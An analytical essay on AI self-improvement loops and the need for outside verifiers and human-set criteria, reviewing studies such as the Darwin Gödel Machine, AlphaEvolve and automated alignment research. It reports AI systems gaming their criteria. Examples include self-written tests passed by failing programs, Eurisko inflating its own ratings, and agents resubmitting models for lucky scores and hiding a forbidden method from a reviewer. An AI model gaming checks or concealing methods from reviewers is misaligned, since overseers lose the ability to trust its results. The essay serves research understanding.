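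Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a stricter filter. They gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming, without answers, teachers or software tools. Each model judged its own solutions for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. In the strictest setting, it made each judgement five times, and a solution had to pass all 15. Training on the filtered solutions improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 10.0 and 6.7 points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The checking also mattered in programming, where training on unfiltered answers made the model worse than before and training on filtered ones made it better.

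Repeated checks work well when their errors are independent. Suppose each judgement accepts 98% of correct solutions ($a$) and 60% of wrong ones ($b$). If a solution must pass 15 independent judgements, $a$ falls to 74% and $b$ to about 0.05%, so the ratio $a/b$ rises from 1.6 to over 1,500. But one model's judgements of the same solution aren't independent. If a tenth of the wrong solutions contain a mistake the model never catches, $b$ can't fall below 10%. The ratio is then only about 7 after 15 judgements, and more judgements won't raise it.

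Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such a loop stops. They track the uncertainty $U_s$ of the answers the model gives directly and the uncertainty $U_v$ of the answers it selects after judging several. Lower is better for both. They assume that the difference, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives all improvement:

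$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta k\,(G - G_\infty)$$

Here $G_\infty$ is the gap at which progress ends, and $k$ determines how fast the process runs. The model's direct answers improve faster than its selected ones, so $\alpha > \beta$ and the gap closes exponentially. The final uncertainty of the direct answers is

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

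Suppose $U_s$ starts at 1.0, $U_v$ starts at 0.7, and the gap closes completely. If judging doesn't improve ($\beta = 0$), the uncertainty of the direct answers stops falling at 0.7, where that of the selected answers began. If judging improves a third as fast as answering, it stops at 0.55. A larger starting gap lowers the final uncertainty, but the limit is fixed from the start.

The curves closely fitted ten rounds of training. That supports the exponential shape more than the explanation, because Sun and colleagues assumed the equations rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. A model's uncertainty can also fall as it becomes confident in its mistakes. Accuracy did rise in their experiments, from 30% to 45% for one small model on difficult mathematics, but they measured it on the same questions they used for training.

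They then replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On difficult mathematics, this raised one small model's score by 1.2 points and another's by 3.4. On easier problems it made little difference or slightly lowered scores, probably because the small models had nearly caught up with DeepSeek-V3 there. Whether the outside answers came early or late hardly mattered.

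Another way to raise the limit is to train the verifier. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method in which a model criticises an answer with a reference solution in view, then is trained to criticise equally well without it. The loop kept improving past the point where ordinary reinforcement learning levels off. Nobody graded the criticism, but a person or a system had to supply the reference solutions.

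### Compilers and tests

Compilers and test suites can check a language model's code without sharing the model's misconceptions. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test suite runs the program and compares the results with the expected ones. But the tests cover only what their author thought of. If no list in a sorting program's tests contains a repeated number, a program that deletes duplicates will pass. People therefore have to add tests when they discover new ways for programs to fail. They also have to fix tests that reject correct programs.

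A model can also write the tests, but then it controls the standard by which its work is judged. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play Atari games and to improve them over ten rounds, editing both the program and its tests. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games. Yet its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human player, and its Pong program scored −21, the worst possible result. The model could have earned its perfect test scores without cheating, since a program will pass tests that share its mistaken assumptions.

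Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. It compared each new program with the current one in games that the model couldn't see and rejected the new one if it was clearly worse. The model saw only "accept" or "reject". GPT-5.5's average in Breakout rose to 15.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 7.9 to 30.0. All six models did better with the audit, although there were only three runs of each and the results varied widely. When GPT-5.5 could also see the audit's scores, its average was only 8.3.

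A theorem in the same paper explains why more careful self-testing may not be enough. In the notation used above, it says

$$a - b \le \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ describe the evidence that the system sees when a change is harmless and when it is harmful. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If harmless and harmful changes look the same from inside, TV is zero and no self-check can be better than chance. The theorem doesn't say how often this happens.

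The audit was a program, and no person judged any of the changes, but people set its games and scoring in advance. In a longer loop, each "accept" or "reject" would reveal a little about the hidden games, so the audit could become less reliable and need new ones. A simulator, where one is available, can generate them without taking human time, but somebody has to notice when the real task changes and update the audit. The verifier could instead develop along with the system, but *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which uses this approach, warns that such a verifier can reinforce its own errors.

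### Proof checkers

For a proof checker, $b$ is very close to zero. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules, and a small core program does the final check. People had to write that core once, along with the definitions that describe mathematical objects. Both remain just as reliable as the system that searches for proofs improves.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, with proof steps in place of moves. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean for it to practise on. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Their combined score was at silver-medal level. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

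Mistakes can still get in during the translation, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that $(m - n) + n = m$ for all counting numbers $m$ and $n$ is true in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's subtraction for these numbers never goes below zero, so with $m = 3$ and $n = 5$ the left side is $0 + 5 = 5$, and the claim is false. A mistranslation can also contain contradictory assumptions, which make the formal statement easy to prove but the proof worthless.

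A theorem that is mistranslated into formal language can still be useful for training. It is still a precise problem, and proving it gives the model correct practice, unless so many statements are trivial that the practice is a waste of time. The mistranslation matters when someone wants to rely on the result. A reader then has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the intended one. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it must be repeated for each new theorem. A second model could do the comparison, but it might misunderstand the problem in the same way as the first.

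Recent results have made this division of labour more important. Genewein and colleagues' list of current achievements includes a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many with Lean proofs. No group of referees could read so many papers quickly. For those with Lean proofs, referees can concentrate on whether the statements are right and the results are interesting.

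### Physical experiments

Experiments can catch mistakes that a model shares with all its training data. A test suite or proof checker cannot catch such a mistake if people also built it into the tests or axioms. But someone or something still has to interpret the experiment's measurements.

In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had misidentified some products and treated known compounds as new. The software had identified the products without human help, but people had to check its work to discover that the identifications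 were unreliable.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the average of a thousand readings will also be about two degrees too high. Similarly, repeated judgements by one model don't remove its misconceptions. A second instrument of a different kind can reveal a systematic error, and an automated laboratory could make this comparison itself, so recalibration need not always take human time.

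| Verifier | What people supply once | What still needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and tests | The language rules, the test program, the first tests | Missing cases, wrong expected results, changed requirements |
| Proof checker | The core program, axioms and basic definitions | New definitions, and statements that don't say what was meant |
| Physical experiment | Instruments, procedures, analysis software | Calibration, contamination, wrong interpretations |

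The middle column contains one-off inputs. Most inputs in the right-hand column are recurring, but only some have to come from people, mainly those about what somebody meant or wanted.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more ambitious argument is that no system can check its successor, however good its tools. It starts from the second incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. According to the theorem, if a set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, could be listed by a program, and is consistent, then it can't prove its own consistency. A set of axioms is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

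Suppose a system will accept a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the system would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. A system can verify a successor with weaker axioms, but in a chain of such successors, each would be able to verify less than the one before.

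Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, illustrates improvement by proof. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, program, environment and goal. While it works on its task, another part of the program searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that making the change now will achieve more, as measured by its goal, than continuing to search. It may also rewrite the part that searches. Schmidhuber recognised that Gödel's theorem applies, and that the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose benefit it couldn't prove.

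Gödel's theorem rules out some proofs, but it leaves many others possible and doesn't stop a system from improving itself. A system may well be able to prove that a new sorting program always gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, without proving that all its own reasoning is sound.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't give people a special role either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can see truths that a given formal system can't prove, so minds can't be machines. The usual reply is that people can see these truths only if they know the system is consistent, and for complicated systems they generally don't. If people are willing to assume it's consistent, they can add that assumption to the machine's axioms. Neither the machine nor the people can then prove their own axioms consistent using only those axioms.

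The Gödel machine faces a much more ordinary problem. Whether a change to a neural network will make it better at writing software depends on what software people want, and no one has axioms from which to prove the answer.

### Proof or statistical evidence

Developers test a new model and the old one on a sample of tasks and compare the scores, without proving that the new one is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same method to a self-modifying system. A coding agent edits its own program, and tests on programming problems replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

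The filtering formula shows why improvement doesn't need certainty. Suppose 10% of proposed changes are improvements and the rest do harm. A test that accepts 80% of the improvements and 5% of the harmful changes raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, so 64% of accepted changes are improvements. If gains and losses are equally large, the system gets better on average. But if each harmful change costs twice as much as an improvement adds, it gets worse. The accepted changes have to satisfy

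$$p' \times \text{average gain} > (1 - p') \times \text{average loss}$$

Small improvements take a lot of testing to detect. If two versions each succeed about half the time, each must be tested on around 5,000 independent tasks for a difference of two percentage points to be twice its standard error. A difference of one point requires around 20,000 tasks per version. A loop that makes many small changes may use more computing power to test them than to find them.

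Statistical evidence is weakest for rare disasters. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, but only under conditions like those of the test. A proof covers every case that its statement describes. It may be worth the effort for a component where one failure would be unacceptable, such as the program that keeps an AI system from altering its own audit, if the statement is right and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

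A person who approves a change also supplies statistical evidence, with their own $a$ and $b$. Human reviewers are valuable partly because they make different mistakes from the model, so they can catch errors that it would pass every time. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder for people to see, so the reviewer's $b$ rises. The reviewer's verdict then adds less evidence but takes just as long to obtain.

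## Whether selection and goals must come from people

A test can show that one version of a system fixes more software bugs than another, but not that fixing bugs is the right thing to measure. So someone who accepts that machines can set problems and check answers may still think that people have to choose what to measure.

### The regress argument

1. A loop improves by keeping some changes and discarding others, so it needs a criterion for what to keep.
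2. If the loop adopted that criterion itself, it used another criterion to choose it.
3. The chain can't go back forever, so it ends in a criterion that the loop did not choose.
4. Therefore people must supply that criterion.

Suppose a coding system keeps whichever version of itself fixes the most bugs. Later it starts to select for speed as well, because faster versions make more attempts and so fix more bugs. The system found the speed criterion itself, but adopted it because it helped fix more bugs, which was the goal people had chosen.

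Letting a system rewrite more of itself doesn't obviously remove the need for human input. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second system can improve the part that makes improvements, and a third can improve the second, which leads to an "infinite regress of meta-levels". The paper's solution is a single program that can edit its own improvement procedure, but in the main experiments the program couldn't change the tests it had to pass or the rule that decided which versions to build on.

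The first three steps seem sound. A program could pick a criterion at random, but then the choice would have no reason behind it, and the chain would still end there. Step 4 needs the extra assumption that only people can supply a criterion from outside the loop.

### Evolution and markets

Selection and goals don't have to come from people. In biological evolution, nobody compares the organisms or chooses reproduction as the criterion. Suppose one beetle in 1,000 has a harder shell and leaves 10% more offspring than the others. The odds that a beetle has the harder shell rise by a factor of 1.1 each generation, just as a verifier's filter raises the odds that an answer is correct. After 100 generations, about 93% of a large population has the harder shell.

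Natural selection ran for more than three billion years without people and eventually produced them. Researchers didn't choose most of their own criteria, which came from evolution, upbringing and training. If someone had to choose every criterion, someone would have had to choose theirs too. If people can work with criteria they never chose, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), research on open-ended search began as an attempt to reproduce evolution's endless novelty in software. But evolution favours whatever reproduces, including parasites and some cave fish that have lost their eyes. Farmers who want more milk have to choose which cows to breed. Similarly, AI systems that competed only to get copied might keep getting better at being copied without being useful to people.

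So step 4 is not true of every possible loop. It is much more plausible for loops meant to serve people, because their criterion has to match what people want. Information about what people want has to come from people, though perhaps only once, or from records they have already left.

Markets also select without a central judge. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make a profit, whatever their managers were trying to do. No person has to set the overall criterion, but a market still depends constantly on human choices, because customers decide what to buy. People can supply this input without spending any research time on it. For example, someone who cancels a chatbot subscription helps to select among chatbots, whether or not they mean to.

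### Whether people can set the criterion once

People build AI systems, so in practice they supply the first criterion. They would only have to do this once if the criterion never needed correcting, but a search for high scores also finds results that score well because of mistakes in the scoring.

Some of these mistakes come from chance. Suppose a loop produces 150 versions of a program, all equally good, and the random error in their test scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. With 10,000 versions, it will be nearly 8 points too high. A program can correct this by testing the winner again on new tasks, but retesting doesn't remove a systematic flaw in the scoring.

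Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is an early example of an AI system inflating its own ratings. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could invent new ones and modify old ones. Each heuristic's rating depended on the discoveries it had contributed to. Lenat reported that one new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic found something valuable. He stopped this by putting part of the code where the heuristics couldn't change it.

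Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller in 1981, and again in 1982 under changed rules. Each player designed a fleet of warships within a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets and used the results as an automatic criterion for improving its designs. But Lenat also looked through its work after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted heuristics he thought were bad, and rewarded those he understood and liked. In his 1983 account he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. His selection was clearly a recurring input, but the split is his own estimate, since nobody ran the program without him.

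### AlphaEvolve: users write the evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, needs no such inspections while it runs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which a person defines "what" and the system works out "how". The user provides a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

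1. It takes a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt for a language model, usually with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The evaluation function scores the new program, and promising programs go into the database.

This works well where the criterion is easy to write down. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on, so it has already been part of an improvement loop.

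Writing the evaluation function can take several attempts. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that would measure progress in a step-by-step procedure for simplifying geometric shapes. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve's programs "cheated" by using signals that showed how many steps had happened, a count that changes at every step but reveals nothing about the shape. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the details of an experiment often become clear only once it is under way, and that a user's first statement of a problem often doesn't help AlphaEvolve find the best solution.

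People still do this job in later versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many more problems, says that the user typically provides the evaluator, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* still asks customers to specify the metrics. For one well-defined problem, people need to supply a working evaluation function only once, but a research programme needs another for each new problem.

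### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a benchmark decides

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the coding agent that edits its own program, uses a similar search. The agent reads the logs of its failed tasks to decide which feature to add next. Every version that still works and can edit code goes into an archive, whatever its benchmark score.

A fixed rule picks the next parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has one offspring can therefore be more likely to be picked than one that scores 50% and has five. This keeps promising but little-explored lines going. A rule that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded some ancestors of the best final agent, because they scored lower than their own parents.

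The score on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. A separate run raised the score on another benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes or when the system always built on the latest version. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot without practising on it, so its gains weren't limited to one test. These results are good evidence that a fixed criterion can guide useful self-modification for a while. But the SWE-bench run lasted only about two weeks, and the language model inside the agent never changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses something people want, such as safety, the loop could make the problem worse with each generation.

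Several successors have changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task.

*Hyperagents* goes further by making the improvement procedure itself editable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let it develop on two tasks, predicting the fate of research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the best versions typically scored 0.63, while the original procedure usually stayed at its starting score of zero. Part of this gain came from learning the required answer format, because agents that got the format wrong scored zero. But the system had also learned general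 ways to improve agents, such as keeping records of which changes had worked.

In every case, people supplied the criterion for an improvement, including the expert grades for the mathematics solutions. The systems did more and more of the work of finding improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which the system improved the rule for choosing parents, so people may not set this rule for much longer, though a new rule would still have to score well on some measure.

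### Research questions without a score

A benchmark gives an agent a score to improve, but many research questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

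Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. It also had web access and several AI reviewers to comment on its drafts. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and people stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early ideas. The failures came later, when the agents had to decide what to keep:

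- They dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but neither agent started again.
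- Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software from OpenAI, which also made the model. The model used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, although it did find a realistic dataset.

The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Some members of the team had argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they disclosed this and released much of the material for others to check. The study is decent evidence that research judgment was a weakness of these models in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

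### Research questions with a score

The same model did much better when people supplied a measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The human researchers chose the ten failures, and chose and validated the benchmarks that measured them.

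Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes, receive a score and try again, and the agents could read about each other's results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

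For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks. The researchers used the geometric mean to favour methods that improved results on every benchmark. A method that achieves 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.02 on another has an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of only 0.1. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

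For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

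In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to selection, the agents started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that when agents have a good measure of success and can make a few hundred quick attempts, an experienced person's choice of where to start adds little. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same published research.

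The agents also sometimes tried to game the criterion. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to hide a forbidden method from the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. The monitor may have missed other cases of cheating.

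In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours it reached 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to a real improvement loop, because one AI model was helping to train a stronger one. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

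People set the goals of this work in a form the agents could use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that a failure nobody has identified has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve. Benchmarks also become too easy as models get better, so someone has to revise them. The researchers suggest that AI could help with both jobs by predicting new kinds of failure and turning a few examples of a failure into a test.

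### Keeping people involved by choice

Some researchers think developers shouldn't try to remove people from the loop, even if they could. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. They would measure how well a model collaborates, train it to collaborate better, and have people and AI share every stage of the work, from choosing problems to analysing errors.

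Weston and Foerster give two main reasons for co-improvement, in which people and AI work together to improve AI. It should be faster, because AI can't yet fully improve itself and people and AI are good at different things. It should also be safer, because a system working alone might pursue a definition of progress that ignores human needs, whereas people who take part at every step can change its direction. Weston and Foerster expect the process to end in a system that could improve itself, and they want people to remain part of decisions even then. Foerster has also worked on self-improvement, as a co-author of *Hyperagents*.

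Their paper is a position paper with no experiments, but the two 2026 studies bear on the claim about speed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plausible ideas and could do the engineering. A person who told them to abandon a weak approach on the second day might have helped a lot. In the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, human direction at the start made no measurable difference. Neither study tested people and AI working together throughout, which is what Weston and Foerster propose. If the advantage of working together depends on people having skills that AI lacks, it could disappear as AI improves.

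The claim about safety depends on people noticing when something is wrong, not on their being faster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes important tasks that are hard to supervise. People and AI agents could miss the same errors in such work and become wrongly confident in the result. A person who approves work they can't judge adds little protection. But removing people also has a drawback. Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from its own experience, accept that this would leave people fewer chances to intervene.

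### Whether research taste is a learnable skill

The argument from speed would be much weaker if AI could learn research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before seeing the results. People learn it from teachers, published papers and their own failed projects, and AI could learn from much of the same material. Part of taste is predicting results, and every experiment shows whether a prediction was right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a model on the results of past experiments to forecast which methods will work, so that agents can save expensive experiments for the best candidates.

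Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, although they gave major and minor faults similar weight. The AI reviewers also rejected nearly every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

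*Hyperagents* offers some indirect evidence on how well AI can judge papers of varying quality. After self-improvement, its agents correctly predicted 71% of AI conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers, compared with 63% for an earlier AI reviewer. The difference may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the new result runs from 59% to 75%. The papers and decisions were public, so some of them may also have been in the language model's training data.

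Conference decisions are a poor measure of taste. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed about a quarter of the time, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Judging from its logs, about half of the papers in the *Hyperagents* sample had been accepted. The NeurIPS figures imply that a second committee would agree with the first on only about 67% of such a sample. AI may therefore already predict these decisions about as well as another committee would, but this doesn't show that it can tell which research will matter.

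Learning to judge which lines of research are worth pursuing would take an AI much longer, because the feedback is slow. A training run can show whether an idea worked in 30 minutes, and an agent can try hundreds. It may take years to find out whether a new line of research was worthwhile, and there are few finished examples to learn from. People face the same shortage, so it is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't mean that only people can have taste.

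Taste includes judging which results matter, and even perfect forecasts would not settle that. Two laboratories could agree on what each experiment would find and still rank the experiments differently, because one wants cheaper models and the other wants safer ones. An AI system could learn to predict either ranking, but that would not determine which one it should follow. If a laboratory's aims changed, someone would have to tell the system, or it would have to infer the change from what people there said and did.

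## Whether progress stalls when human-made data runs out

An AI system with good research taste would still owe much of its ability to human material, such as textbooks, published code and practice tasks that experts wrote. As systems improve, developers may run out of this material or find that systems have nothing left to learn from it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could advance, argues that AI can eventually improve without new human data, but that losing it will slow progress.

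His subject is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, while the supply of computer chips grows only slowly. He divides data shortages into three kinds:

| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data it has | More coding tasks of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
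| Coverage | Data on skills missing from the collection | How to operate machines in a factory |

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much once AI does the research. Better software achieves the same ability with less computing and data, and researchers can test many ideas on one dataset. He is more concerned about the data's quality and coverage.

Although he is optimistic about progress after AI takes over AI research, he also accepts that data shortages could significantly delay that point. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose experiments. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

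### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or things people have made. Below the ceiling, developers extract good data that already exists in some form. They filter out bad web pages, record experts at work, or train a model to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its systems.

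Once AI systems match the best human work, there are no better human examples to record, so people or machines have to construct the training data. A system can think about a problem for a long time, and developers can then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search in this way. An expert can also set a problem that no person could solve but whose answer the expert can check. If a model solves it, that solution is better than any human demonstration.

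Setting such problems is getting harder. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who helps train models. He writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and sees the answer half an hour later.

Davidson expects a one-time slowdown in progress when systems pass the ceiling. He suggests it may be small, since data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed. In a footnote, Forethought considers a model with the opposite result. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past trends already reflect that difficulty, and progress could speed up once it ends. Davidson finds this less likely, because constructing data seems fundamentally different from extracting it.

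How hard it is to construct useful training data probably depends on how reliably its quality can be checked. In Go, a program could use the rules to identify better moves at any level of play. But when a model thinks longer about a legal brief, it produces better training data only if something can recognise the better brief. Human reviewers become less reliable at this as the model overtakes them. The limit of human-made data should therefore matter least in mathematics and code, where results are easier to check.

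### The paradigm tax

The "paradigm tax" comes from a lack of human writing about new methods. Davidson notes that language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They know a lot about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it. A system that matches human researchers at working with the Transformer could then fall behind them at working with its replacement.

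Adding a paper about a new method to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because current models need to see an idea used in many different contexts to learn it. Developers could have AI write thousands of varied examples or find ways to train models with fewer, but both take time and computing power. They could also avoid unfamiliar methods, but then they would miss some good ones. These problems would end once AI could learn a new idea from about as little material as a person needs.

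A reader commenting on the Forethought essay suggests that inefficient learning could matter more than Davidson thinks, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field. If an AI system needs far more examples than a person to update its taste, research may not accelerate much until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

### Tests with unfamiliar programming languages

Results in rare programming languages give a rough idea of how much worse models perform when human-made data is scarce. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the highest score in any obscure language was 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

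This overstates how much worse models do in unfamiliar languages, because the inventors of the languages tested made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, and had at most five rounds to correct a program. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a new language for ordinary programming. Even when the models could search Cangjie's documentation and code, 56–61% of their failures came from using the syntax of other languages.

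Developers can sometimes pay the tax cheaply. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, worked with Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, open models with up to 756 billion parameters failed to write a single working program on a set of 100 tasks. Chargeishvili then produced training data in three main steps:

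1. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a large language model, wrote about 10,000 programs from instructions in plain English.
2. The Form software ran each program, and the process discarded those that failed or gave trivial results.
3. Another model checked whether the remaining programs did what the instructions asked.

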